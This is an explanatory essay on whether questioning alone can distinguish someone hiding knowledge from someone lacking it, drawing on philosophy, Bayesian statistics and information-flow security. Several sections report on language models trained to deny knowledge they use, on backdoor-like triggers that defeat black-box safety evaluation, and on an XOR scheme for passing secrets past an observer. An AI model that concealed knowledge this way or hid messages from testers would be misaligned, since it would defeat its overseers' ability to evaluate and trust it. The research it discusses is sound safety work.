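# Can Behaviour Alone Tell Someone Hiding a Secret from Someone Who Does Not Know It?

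## What it means to hide knowledge and to lack it

Someone who hides knowledge and someone who lacks it can give the same answers. Suppose an investigator asks two people for the four-digit code to a safe. One knows the code but will never tell, and the other never learned it. Both say "I don't know", and the investigator must work out whether any further question could show who knows the code. Versions of this problem come up in philosophy, economics, forensic psychology and the testing of computer systems, including language models.

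The person who knows the code is a secret-keeper, an agent that knows something and acts so that others do not learn that it knows. The other person is a non-knower, an agent that lacks that knowledge. Each is a black box to the investigator, a system that a tester can study only by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. Here the inputs are questions, the outputs are answers, and the transcript is the record of both.

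Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, traced the black-box problem to electrical engineering, where an engineer is given a sealed box with terminals and must deduce what he can about its contents. Sometimes the box really was secret, as when a sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth sending back for repair. Ashby called the record of such an investigation a "protocol" and gave a psychiatric interview as one example. He concluded that an experimenter can learn from the box whatever can be obtained by reworking the protocol, "all that, and nothing more".

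That conclusion has two limits. First, the tester chooses which inputs and outputs to use, and any real system has indefinitely many of both. A film of the interview would record a blush, for example, but an exchange of letters would not. Second, the investigator may know things that did not come from the box, such as that one of the two people used to work for the owner of the safe. A tester who can examine a system's internal workings has white-box access.

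A policy is the rule that gives an agent's response, or the probabilities of its responses, to every possible history of inputs, whereas a transcript records only what the agent did say. The policy can be written as π(a | h), the probability that the agent gives answer a after history h. If h is the single question "What is the code?", then π("I don't know" | h) is 1, or close to it, for both people. The policy also gives probabilities when h is a three-hour interrogation, a bribe, or a question that nobody will ever think of. A disposition is what an agent would do in circumstances that may never arise, so a policy amounts to a complete list of an agent's dispositions to respond.

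### Silence, denial and imitation

The secret-keeper can refuse to answer (silence), say "I don't know" when the investigator asks for the code (denial), or answer every question as an ignorant person would (imitation). The English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon made a similar distinction in the early seventeenth century. His essay *Of simulation and dissimulation* distinguishes secrecy, where a man gives no sign of what he is, dissimulation, where he gives signs that he is not what he is, and simulation, where he actively pretends to be what he is not.

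Bacon also saw why silence fails to protect a secret. Questioners press a man until he shows an inclination one way or the other, and if he stays quiet they "gather as much by his silence, as by his speech". Someone who doesn't know the secret has no reason to refuse to answer, so if one of the two people answers freely and the other will not discuss the safe, the investigator has some evidence of which one is hiding knowledge.

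Denial works better, but it answers only the direct question. The investigator can go on to ask how many digits the code has, what the person would guess if they had to, and whether they would bet ten pounds that it does not start with a 7. Someone who does not know the code guesses blindly and bets accordingly. Someone who has only decided to deny everything must improvise, most obviously by never guessing the true code. Blind guessing would hit a four-digit code about once in 10,000 tries, so never guessing it differs very slightly from what someone who does not know it would do. Any difference in output that depends on the secret is a leak, even if no one states the secret.

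To imitate ignorance, the secret-keeper must answer every possible question as he would have if he had never learned the code. Where an ignorant person would guess, he must give each answer as often as that person would. The two people may still differ in accent or patience, but those differences are not leaks, because they would exist even if neither person knew the code. Silence and denial, however well performed, leave a difference that does come from knowing the code, which perfect imitation by definition removes. Whether any real person or machine can imitate ignorance perfectly is an empirical question.

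Connelly, Zweig and colleagues (2012) give a slightly different list for offices. Over three studies, they found that people hide knowledge at work by evasive hiding, rationalized hiding or playing dumb, and that distrust predicts all three. InPsych's *Hiding knowledge from your colleagues* (2019) explains that an evasive colleague gives wrong, misleading or incomplete information, a rationalizing one offers a justification, and one who plays dumb pretends to be unaware of what the other wants. In the safe case, an evasive person would name a false code, which the investigator can try on the door. A person who rationalizes, for example by saying "the owner has forbidden me to say", admits to knowing the code. Playing dumb is denial, and it becomes imitation only if the person keeps it up under every later question.

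### Hiding the code and hiding that one knows it

Someone who says "the owner has forbidden me to say" keeps the code secret but reveals that they are concealing something. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) uses the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets. A secret is shallow when its target knows or suspects that someone is concealing information, and deep when the target has no idea. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her, but not what he said there, the secret is shallow. If she does not know that any meeting took place, the secret is deep. Pozen treats the two as ends of a continuum.

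The safe example falls somewhere in between. The investigator knows that a code exists and probably suspects the person he is questioning, so nothing about the situation is deep in Scheppele's sense. The secret-keeper is protecting both the digits and the fact that he knows them. Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies* makes the same distinction using the example of two friends who are getting divorced. Someone who hides the divorce normally also hides that they know about it, but Mahon calls these "distinct secrets".

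A person can reveal that they know a secret without revealing the secret itself. Bergman (2026), in *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!*, studied a Swedish forum thread, then more than sixteen years old, about the location of a secret government bunker from the Cold War. One contributor said that he and several others knew the location but would never dream of posting it. Bergman deliberately did not check whether such claims were accurate, and a reader of the thread could not have told a contributor who knew from one who was bluffing. Dentith (2023), in *Secrets and Privacy*, notes that a person can appear secretive without keeping any secrets. So people who don't know a secret can also imitate people who do.

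Definitions of secrecy differ in how much of this they cover. The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Mahon discusses, held that keeping a secret from someone means intentionally blocking information, or evidence of it, from reaching that person. Mahon objects that this definition requires the blocking to succeed, whereas a person who hides the divorce from a friend has kept a secret even if the friend already knows. Scheppele defines a secret as information that someone intentionally withholds from someone else. This avoids the problem, but Mahon finds it too broad, because it would count an airline passenger who does not mention his salary to the stranger in the next seat as keeping a secret, when he is merely being reticent.

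On Mahon's own definition, A keeps a secret from B in an exchange when four things hold:

- A believes something;
- A believes that B does not believe it;
- A believes that it is relevant to the current purposes of the exchange;
- A does not assert it to B.

The person with the code meets all four conditions, but saying "I don't know" is a lie and so goes beyond keeping a secret, which for Mahon involves no deception. Bok's phrase about blocking evidence comes closer to describing the purpose of imitation.

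Psychologists used to study secrecy as something people do in conversation. *Is it Better to Share or Hide a Secret?* (Cottier, 2024) describes a 1995 experiment in which Julie Lane and Daniel Wegner asked people to keep the word "mountain" from a questioner while memorizing a nine-digit number. The participants had more trouble than normal recalling the number. Hiding the word took effort that someone who didn't know it would not have needed. More recently, Slepian and Kalokerinos have defined secrecy as an intention to keep information unknown from one or more others. An intention can exist without any act, so on this definition the secret-keeper has a secret before the investigator arrives and may never have to hide it.

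### Three meanings of "same behaviour"

Saying that the secret-keeper and the non-knower behave the same way can mean that one conversation with each produced the same transcript. This is a weak claim, because two policies that differ almost everywhere can still agree on a handful of questions. If answers depend partly on chance, even two people with the same policy can produce different transcripts, since one may say "I don't know" and the other "no idea".

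A stronger claim is that the two would give the same answers to every question that a tester could afford to ask. Testers have limited time and money, and there are things they may not do. Let T be the set of all histories of inputs within a given tester's reach. The claim is then that

π_K(a | h) = π_N(a | h) for every answer a and every history h in T,

where K is the secret-keeper and N the non-knower. Two agents that meet this condition are indistinguishable to that tester, and they may still differ outside T. Change the example a little, so that the secret-keeper has promised to give the code to anyone who recites a certain line from a certain poem. The investigator could question him for a month without trying that line. His policy differs from the non-knower's all the same, and a tester with more time, or better luck, would find the difference.

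In the strongest claim, T contains every possible input. No line of poetry, threat or bribe would then distinguish someone hiding the secret from someone who does not know it, and extra time would not help. But the claim still depends on what counts as an input. If the investigator may only talk, "every possible input" does not include a brain scan.

Arguments about hidden knowledge depend on which of these senses of identical behaviour someone means. The claim that identical behaviour leaves a questioner no evidence requires only that the two agents would give the same answers, with the same probabilities, to the questions the questioner asks. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about people who feel pain and never show it needs the strongest sense, or something close to it. An investigator who reports that two people behaved identically has usually observed identical behaviour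 only in the weakest sense, and infers the rest.

### People who resemble a secret-keeper

Someone who once learned the code but has forgotten it no longer knows it, at least in the sense of being able to recite it, though he might recognize the digits if he saw them. Claims to have forgotten are hard to check. Dentith gives the example of John Key, the former prime minister of New Zealand, who said he could not remember which side he had taken over the 1981 Springbok tour, a visit by South Africa's rugby team that caused widespread unrest. Many New Zealanders thought he was hiding his view, because he was a rugby fan, he had been in his early twenties at the time, and either answer would have lost him votes. These reasons all came from outside the answer, since a man who had forgotten would also say "I don't remember."

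Other people know something but cannot say it. A caretaker may be able to enter the code to a safe but not recite it, even though he isn't hiding it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for something comparable in three small language models. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. They then compared rankings based on the model's word probabilities with rankings from a simple classifier that used the model's internal states. The classifier's rankings showed 40% more knowledge on average, with the gap ranging from 14% to 57% across the models. On 9% of about 1,700 questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

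Ranking an answer first is a weak form of knowledge, which partly limits what this result proves. Hidden knowledge in this sense also strictly requires the internal ranking to beat every possible external ranking, and Gekhman and colleagues could test only a few common ones. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a failure to answer as proof of either ignorance or concealment. Drawing out such knowledge is called elicitation, a term that covers any method of getting an agent to show knowledge or ability that it does not show by default.

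A person may also stay quiet because nobody asked. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Costs of the Secrets We Keep* points out that some secrets need no active hiding because they never come up in conversation. Other people who stay quiet have no secret at all. Dentith's example is the adulterer who protests that he would have told if he had been asked. If that is true, his policy differs sharply from a secret-keeper's. One question would have revealed the difference, but without it the transcripts look the same.

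### Why the question arises for language models

A language model is a program that takes a text, gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It therefore has a policy in the exact sense above, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine that policy. The question arises because training can teach a model both to use a fact and to deny knowing it, and most people who deal with the model see only its replies.

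*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports doing this deliberately with three families of models. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but, when asked directly, denied knowing the user's gender. In the terms of the safe example, this was denial without imitation. A model that did not know the user's gender would have had no reason to fit its replies to a woman, so the replies revealed the knowledge the model denied having.

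## The argument that identical behaviour leaves no evidence

The argument has three premises:

1. A secret-keeper can follow the same policy as some non-knower.
2. The tester sees only the transcript.
3. The tester's verdict depends only on the transcript and on what the tester believed beforehand.

If all three hold, no test of this kind can separate that secret-keeper from that non-knower.

The proof uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose the investigator thinks, before he asks anything, that there is a 30% chance that the man in front of him is hiding the code. Write K for "this man is a secret-keeper", N for "this man is a non-knower" and t for the transcript of the interview. After the interview, the probability of K should be

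P(K | t) = P(t | K) P(K) / [P(t | K) P(K) + P(t | N) P(N)].

P(t | K) and P(t | N) are the likelihoods, meaning the probabilities of getting this transcript from a secret-keeper and from a non-knower. If both equal some number L, then

P(K | t) = 0.3L / (0.3L + 0.7L) = 0.3.

L cancels, so the investigator's probability for K stays at 30% however many questions he asks. With many questions, it is easier to work in odds. The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(t | K) / P(t | N). Here the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 7.

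Skilful questioning does not help. Let the investigator ask n questions, choosing each one in the light of the answers so far, and let hᵢ stand for everything that the two men have said up to and including question i. The probability of the transcript is the chance that he asks each question multiplied by the chance that the man gives each answer. The investigator does not know which kind of man he faces, so his own choices have the same probability either way and cancel. What remains is

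P(t | K) / P(t | N) = [π_K(a₁ | h₁) / π_N(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π_K(aₙ | hₙ) / π_N(aₙ | hₙ)],

and every factor is 1 if the two policies agree wherever his questions can lead. The cancelling would fail if someone who already knew the truth chose the questions. A colleague who pressed only the guilty about the safe would put evidence into the transcript even if the answers contained none.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the same limit in terms of errors. When K and N are equally likely at the start, even the best test is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between a set of transcripts' probability under K and its probability under N. If the policies are identical, TV is zero and the best test is wrong half the time, no better than a coin toss. If the prior probability of K is instead 30%,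 the investigator can always answer "he does not know" and be wrong only 30% of the time, but that answer doesn't depend on the interview. Srivastava applies the formula to AI models that match a safe model on every input except rare triggers, and extends the analysis to evaluators who choose each query after seeing the earlier replies.

The second premise depends on what the transcript records. An interview transcript, for example, includes a pause only if someone timed it. *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, by O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, describes a program that reads a secret number, loops forever if the number is 0, and otherwise prints a 1. The program can print only a 1, but when it does, an observer can tell that the number was not 0.

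An experienced investigator may object to the third premise, saying he can just tell who knows the code. If he is reacting to pauses or tone of voice, those belong in the transcript, and the secret-keeper has to imitate them too. If he is reacting to gossip about the man, that belongs in the 30%. A hunch with neither source is unconnected to whether the man knows the code, so it cannot improve the verdict.

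### Which ignorant person to imitate

The first premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. Some ignorant people answer "I don't know" to everything and refuse to guess or bet. Anyone can copy that policy, and the investigator cannot tell the copy from an ignorant person who behaves that way. But he usually doesn't know which sort of ignorant person the man in front of him would be, if he is ignorant at all. Suppose that one ignorant person in five refuses to guess, and that every secret-keeper refuses. A refusal is then five times as likely from a secret-keeper, and it raises the investigator's probability that the man is hiding a secret from 30% to 68%.

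To keep him at 30%, secret-keepers as a group must refuse, guess and joke in the same proportions as people who don't know the code. They will if each acts as he would have if he didn't know it, provided that people who learn codes are otherwise like people who don't. Each secret-keeper then has to know what he would have said, including the wrong guesses, hesitations and tempting mistakes.

Mazor et al. (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, found that people are good at pretending not to know something. In the study, 1,001 adults played Battleship or Hangman, five games normally and five with the solution on the screen throughout. In the second five, they had to act as though they could not see the solution, and they earned a bonus if their clicks resembled those of players without hints. Battleship players took about 16 clicks whether or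 not they were pretending. After hitting both squares of a small boat, pretenders clicked next to it 22% of the time, as if to check whether it was part of a larger submarine, compared with 52% for players who really did not know. Other participants who watched replays identified the pretenders 51% of the time, no better than chance.

The imitation was still imperfect. A simple classifier using three summary figures, such as the median time per decision, distinguished pretend games from real ones with 72% accuracy in Battleship and 60% in Hangman. A pretender's games were also too similar to one another. In Battleship, the standard deviation of the number of misses per game was 1.6 in pretend play and 2.6 in real play. Any one of the pretend games could have come from a player who was really guessing, but real guessers have very lucky and very unlucky games more often.

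In one Hangman puzzle, players had to continue a half-finished game in which the answer was a fruit, _A_A_A. Of those playing normally, 90% chose B or N, the missing letters of BANANA. Among players who knew the answer and pretended not to, 78% chose B or N when the answer was BANANA, but only 29% did when it was PAPAYA. Many in the PAPAYA group realised that an ignorant player would not start with P, but failed to predict that such a player would think of BANANA at once. Mazor et al. interpret the errors in pretend play as people acting out a simplified picture of their own minds, rather than as concealed information slipping out. The distinction hardly matters to a tester, because the choice of letter depended on the secret and so revealed information about it.

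So the first premise was nearly true of these players if the tester was another person watching a replay, but false if the tester had a classifier.

Language models that simulate people have a similar problem. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that they struggle to "unknow" what they know and to attempt a problem by a wrong method that a real person would use. The paper describes a possible remedy, in which a second model estimates the probability that someone with a given background would know a fact and lets the answer through with that probability. If the estimate were accurate, the right proportion of simulated people would know the fact.

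### What a small leak is worth

Suppose that people hiding a secret hesitate on 12% of questions and people who don't know it hesitate on 10%. The total variation distance between the two response distributions is 0.02, so a tester who starts at even odds and asks only one question will be wrong at least 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Small amounts of evidence add up, however. A hesitation multiplies the odds of K by 0.12/0.10 = 1.2, and a prompt answer multiplies them by 0.88/0.90, or about 0.978. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the unit of evidence is then the nat. A hesitation is worth +0.182 nats and a prompt answer −0.0225. If the man really is a secret-keeper, each question gives on average

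0.12 × ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.90) ≈ 0.0021 nats.

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so any leak yields some evidence on average. Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence. That requires about 2,200 independent questions, or six hours at one question every ten seconds. Starting from a 30% probability, it would take about 2,600 questions.

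The number of questions needed depends heavily on the size of the leak. If secret-keepers hesitated on 14% of questions, the investigator would need fewer than 600, and at 11% about 8,500. These figures are averages. After 2,200 questions at the original rates, the total evidence has a standard deviation of about 3 nats, and for roughly one secret-keeper in fourteen it would suggest that they did not know the secret.

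### The tester's baseline

That calculation assumes that the investigator knows the 10% and the 12%, and that they apply to the man he is questioning. But some ignorant people hesitate a lot and others hardly at all. Suppose that their personal rates follow a bell curve around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that secret-keepers' rates have the same spread around 12%. If unlimited questions established that this man hesitates on exactly 12% of them, the investigator's 30% would rise to only 35% and stay there, because that rate is only 1.25 times as common among secret-keepers as among ignorant people. The investigator, like a secret-keeper, has to work out how the man would behave if he were ignorant, but the investigator may never have met him before.

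Researchers who test language models have tried to construct the missing baseline. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to play survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure products. They paired each real product with an invented one whose name looked similar, such as "Psyllyer humb" for "Psyllium husk". The simulated respondents never claimed to know the real products, yet they rated those with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented twins on a seven-point scale.

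Whether this is a leak depends on how someone who does not know the secret would behave. Someone who had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb, because it sounds more like a real supplement. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their matching was imperfect and that, without ratings from people who do not know the products, they cannot say how far the models are from real respondents.

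Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, used real ignorance as the baseline. They told nine models to forecast the outcomes of 477 questions using only what someone could have known before 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had to imitate ignorance. Others happened afterwards, so the ignorance was real. The instruction closed only 48% of the accuracy gap between the two groups of events.

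The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, whose answers only one of them could have seen. On an error scale where always answering "50%" scores 0.25, that model scored 0.136 and the other 0.204, though the two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have seen. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but the model that doesn't know the answers is now a different model from the one that might.

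### Noninterference

The best baseline for an agent is the same agent without the secret. Computer science has a definition of secrecy based on that comparison. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) considers shared machines on which some users are allowed to see things that others are not. One group of users is noninterfering with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group sees.

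To make this exact, let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let out(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. Let w − G be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if

out(u, w) = out(u, w − G) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands for creating and changing the file do not interfere with a certain user, the machine will always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone has done with it. The user sees the same reply in every run, though it is true in some and false in others. SRI, the research institute where they developed the idea, credits it with providing the formal basis for military systems that handle several levels of classified material.

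In the safe example, the command to be deleted is the owner telling the man the code. Noninterference holds if the investigator would see the same answers with or without that event. Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic. For an agent that answers partly by chance, the corresponding condition, which defines perfect hiding exactly, is that the answers have the same probabilities in both cases.

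Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why nobody can check noninterference by reading one transcript. An auditor can check some rules one run at a time, such as "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file." Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule a trace property and define it as the set of runs that obey it. Under noninterference, whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in another. They therefore call noninterference a hyperproperty, which is a set of sets of runs. Each set of runs is the whole behaviour of one permitted system.

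A transcript in which a man says "I don't know" forty times may come from someone who hides the code perfectly, or from someone who would have chatted freely if he had never learned it. To tell which, the investigator would need to see how the same man behaves both when he knows the code and when he doesn't, but the man either learned the code or did not. Mazor et al. came close to observing both cases by giving different players the same fruit puzzle with different answers.

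A tester can rerun software with a different secret. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes in which a model speaks for a character who cannot perceive or understand something in the model's input. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. If replies name their own scene's fact more often than the twin's, guessing cannot explain the difference. Eleven models with downloadable weights leaked heavily, while most proprietary models rarely did. Because both twins contain a fact to hide, the method detects leaks of the fact itself but could miss behaviour that shows only that the model is hiding something.

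An observer can learn about a secret even when every possible secret remains consistent with what they see, so requiring only that consistency is weaker than requiring identical behaviour. A lecture in Purdue University's *Noninterference and nondeducability* gives an example. A user asks for a letter in a secret file, and the system returns the true letter 99.9% of the time and a random one otherwise. No reply rules out any letter, but with 26 letters to choose from, the reply "E" is about 26,000 times as likely if the true letter is E as if it is Q.

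Clarkson and Schneider's own example has the same weakness once it includes probabilities. Their system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. If the system picks each of the three options with equal probability, it outputs a 1 two thirds of the time when the secret is 1 and one third of the time when the secret is 0. So a secret-keeper gains little from giving answers that an ignorant person might have given, unless he also gives them about as often as an ignorant person would.

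### A secret combined with a coin flip

Whether an answer reveals anything also depends on what else the listener has seen. Let z be a secret bit that is 1 if the last digit of the code is odd and 0 if it is even. The secret-keeper tosses a fair coin and sets x to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. He then announces y = z XOR x (exclusive or), which is 1 if z and x differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Secret z | Coin x | Announcement y |
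|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The announced bit y is 1 half the time, whatever the value of z. Someone who hears only the announcement therefore learns nothing about the code, and a man who didn't know the code and called out random bits would sound the same. The coin toss x alone reveals nothing about the code either, but anyone who knows both x and y can compute y XOR x, which equals z. Fourteen tosses would be enough to pass on all four digits, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and there are only 10,000 codes.

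The investigator, who did not see the coin, and the accomplice, who did, are in effect two testers with different transcripts. The second premise therefore has to cover everything a tester can put together, including things that look like noise. Even the accomplice has to trust that the bit is real, because an ignorant man could go through the same routine with a bit he had made up, and the accomplice would decode it without noticing anything wrong until he tried the safe.

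O'Neill and colleagues discuss a version of the trick by Wittbold and Johnson, in which a program tosses the coin. The program shows the result, x, to a user with access to secrets, reads a bit y from that user, and sends x XOR y to a user without access. If the second user cannot predict the coin, he cannot work out what the first user typed, because either bit could have produced the output. But a first user who wants to pass on a bit z can type z XOR x, and the program will send x XOR z XOR x, which is z.

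The leak came from how the first user chose his inputs after seeing the coin, so protecting each input was not enough. O'Neill and colleagues therefore define noninterference over strategies, the functions that determine a user's next input from what has already happened on his channel. A program is secure if replacing one secret strategy with any other does not change what the second user might see. A strategy here is much the same as a policy.

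### Showing knowledge and showing ignorance

Suppose the investigator presses the man to guess, the man says "7294", and that is the code. If the investigator thinks a secret-keeper would let the code slip in 1% of interviews, against 1 in 10,000 for a blind guess, the likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.0001 = 100, and his probability that the man knows the code rises from 30% to 98%. With an eight-digit code and the same slip rate, the ratio would be a million. Even if secret-keepers rarely slip, a slip is strong evidence as long as lucky guesses are much rarer.

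The investigator has to be careful with the figure of 1 in 10,000, which is the chance of hitting a four-digit code in one random guess. A man who offers 500 different codes has a 5% chance of hitting the right one. His chances also improve if the code is the owner's birthday, or if the investigator has accidentally revealed a digit or two.

Even if a right guess suggests that a man knows the code, a wrong guess need not suggest that he doesn't. A perfect imitator guesses wrong exactly as often as an ignorant man, so the likelihood ratio is 1 after one wrong guess and still 1 after a thousand. If the secret-keeper is clumsier and never says the true code, each wrong guess multiplies the odds that he is hiding it by 1/0.9999. About 46,000 wrong guesses in a row would raise those odds a hundredfold, if an ignorant man would guess blindly and independently each time.

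The investigator can show that someone knows the code with a single answer that an ignorant man would almost never give, but he can show that someone does not know it only by ruling out every policy a secret-keeper might follow, including perfect imitation. The hesitation test has the same limit. With reliable baselines, about 2,300 questions could distinguish an ignorant man from a secret-keeper who hesitates on 12% of them, but no number could distinguish him from one who has learned to hesitate on 10%, as an ignorant man does.

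Teachers treat wrong answers as evidence of ignorance, and they are usually right to. Suppose a pupil who knows the answer to a question with four options gets it right 95% of the time, and a pupil who does not know it guesses. The first pupil answers wrongly 5% of the time and the second 75% of the time, so a wrong answer multiplies the odds of ignorance by 15. But the 95% depends on the pupil wanting the marks. If someone has paid the pupil to fail, a wrong answer may be no evidence of ignorance, and the investigator has the same problem with a man who could go to prison for knowing the code.

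## Whether knowledge can exist without any difference in behaviour

If a secret-keeper copies an ignorant man perfectly, the investigator learns nothing by talking to him. Most people would say that the secret-keeper still knows the code and the investigator has failed to find out. Some twentieth-century philosophers held views that imply this makes no sense. If knowing the code is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, then two men with exactly the same dispositions cannot differ in whether they know it, so the investigator has missed nothing.

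### Knowledge and belief as dispositions

Logical behaviourism, also called analytical behaviourism, is a theory about the meaning of mental words. It differs from the behaviourism of psychologists such as John B. Watson, who wanted psychology to study behaviour rather than mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, analytical behaviourists think that when we attribute a belief to someone, we are saying what the person might do in particular situations, not describing an inner state. On this view, someone's belief that she has a dental appointment at two o'clock is just her tendency to turn up then, together with other tendencies like it.

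Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, traced the idea to mathematical logic. Whitehead and Russell had identified the number two with the set of all two-membered sets, so that they could treat statements about numbers as statements about sets. Around 1930, philosophers in Vienna hoped to translate all talk of mental events into talk of actual and possible behaviour in the same way. Nobody carried out the translation, and by the time Putnam wrote, its defenders had retreated to the weaker claim that some statements about behaviour follow from the meanings of mental words. They might say, for example, that the meaning of "pain" implies that people in pain normally wince or cry out.

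The Vienna philosophers also thought that the meaning of a statement lies in the observations that would verify it. Someone who accepts this, and who counts only behaviour as an observation, will think the sentence "He knows the code, but nothing he could ever do would show it" is meaningless.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the fullest account of knowing and believing as dispositions, though he did not usually call himself a behaviourist. In his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949), saying that a sleeping man knows French means that he would respond sensibly if someone spoke French to him or showed him a French newspaper, not that something is going on inside him while he sleeps. Nor do we take the statement back because he fails to respond when drunk or in a panic.

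Ryle thought that "know" and "believe" both stand for dispositions, but that "believe" stands for a tendency and "know" for a capacity, like a skill. A man who believes that the ice is thin skates warily, warns other people, shudders and imagines disasters. To know something, on his view, is to be "equipped to get something right". This is why we ask how a person knows something but why he believes it.

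The difference between a capacity and a tendency matters for secrets, because people can keep a capacity for years without using it. A man who can swim does not lose the ability by staying away from water. A man who never uses the code can still open the safe, so he still knows the code on Ryle's account. His belief that the code is 7294 is harder to explain as a tendency, because something that would never show under any conditions is hardly a tendency.

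Ryle held that people normally talk frankly and without preparation, and have to take special pains to keep things back. When someone is on his guard, we must infer from his words and actions what he would have said otherwise. Ryle compared this to finding out what is in a sealed book, which takes hypotheses and evidence, but a perfect imitator supplies no such evidence.

### Why one belief predicts nothing on its own

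Two books published in 1957 attacked the idea that a belief could be a disposition to behave. In *Perceiving*, Chisholm took expectation, the simplest mental state he could find, and tried to define it without using any other mental word. On this definition, to expect something is to be in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if and only if the thing happened, or disrupted if and only if it did not. "Fulfilled" and "disrupted" would have to stand for something a physiologist could measure, such as shock.

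Suppose that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. The definition implies that meeting her there would fulfil his bodily state. But he might meet her and take her for someone else, or meet a stranger and take the stranger for his aunt. He might meet her at the railway station while believing that he is at the bus terminal, and be astonished. Adding a condition to the definition can exclude each case, but the conditions reintroduce the mental terms that the definition was meant to avoid, because they concern what Jones perceives, where he believes he is, whether he is looking for his aunt, and what else he wants.

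Peter Geach similarly argued that how people act on an expectation depends on what they want. Ryle had described a gardener who expects rain and so leaves the watering can in the shed. Geach replied that this follows only if the gardener wants the garden to do well. A corrupt servant who wanted to ruin it might expect rain and act quite differently. Geach also gave the example of Dr Johnson, who did penance in Uttoxeter market place and may have stood there bareheaded waiting for a shower. Someone who did not know that he wanted to do penance could not have told that he was expecting rain. U. T. Place, a philosopher and psychologist sympathetic to Ryle, quotes Geach's passage at length.

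In the safe example too, no particular behaviour follows from the man's belief about the code alone. If he believes that the code is 7294, he will enter it if he wants the safe open and thinks that the keypad works. If he wants to protect the owner, he will say "I don't know", but he may give the code if he believes that the investigator is the owner's lawyer.

Place did not think this refuted Ryle. His example was Ohm's law, by which the current through a conductor is the voltage across it divided by its resistance. Nobody can predict the current from the voltage alone or the resistance alone, yet both are real physical properties. Beliefs and desires could likewise be dispositions that predict behaviour only together.

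The comparison also suggests how a tester might separate the two. One sealed box might contain a 10-volt battery and a 5-ohm resistor in series, and another a 20-volt battery and a 10-ohm resistor in series. If the tester joins the terminals of either box with a plain wire, 2 amps flow. If he connects the terminals through another 5-ohm resistor instead, the first box gives 10/10 = 1 amp and the second 20/15 = 1.33 amps, so he can tell them apart. Similarly, an investigator who offers a reward changes what the man has reason to do without changing what he knows. This works only if some reward would change the man's behaviour.

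Place's reply leaves Chisholm's complaint standing, because a definition of belief that mentions desire, and a definition of desire that mentions belief, go round in a circle. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, offers a way out that philosophers had thought only functionalists could use. (Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states.) The trick is to define all the states at once and replace their names with variables. For the safe, it might go like this:

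There are inner states x, y and z such that hearing the digits tends to cause x; x and y together tend to make a man enter 7294; and x and z together tend to make him say "I don't know". A man knows the code if and only if he is in x.

Here y takes the place of a wish to open the safe and z takes the place of a wish to hide the code, but the definition contains no mental words, so it is no longer circular. A real definition would need many more clauses. Schlosser argues that a behaviourist may use this method because dispositions have causal bases. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, and the variables can stand for whatever underlies a person's dispositions in the same way.

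This repair lets a behaviourist who accepts inner causal bases agree that a man can know something he never shows. Suppose a man is in x and z is always present. He will always say "I don't know", but the definition still counts him as knowing the code, because x would have led him to enter it if y had been present instead. Schlosser still rejects behaviourism, partly because it cannot explain inner speech, and a secret-keeper may well recite the code to himself.

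### Putnam's super-spartans and X-worlders

In a paper presented in December 1961 and published in 1965, Putnam argued that even the weak form of logical behaviourism is wrong. He began with the example of polio. When researchers discovered the virus that causes it, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms had turned out not to have polio. They could also discover that someone with none of the textbook symptoms did have it. "Polio" had always meant the disease normally responsible for the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves, and a cause can be present without its usual effects. Putnam thought that pain is related to wincing and groaning as polio is to its symptoms.

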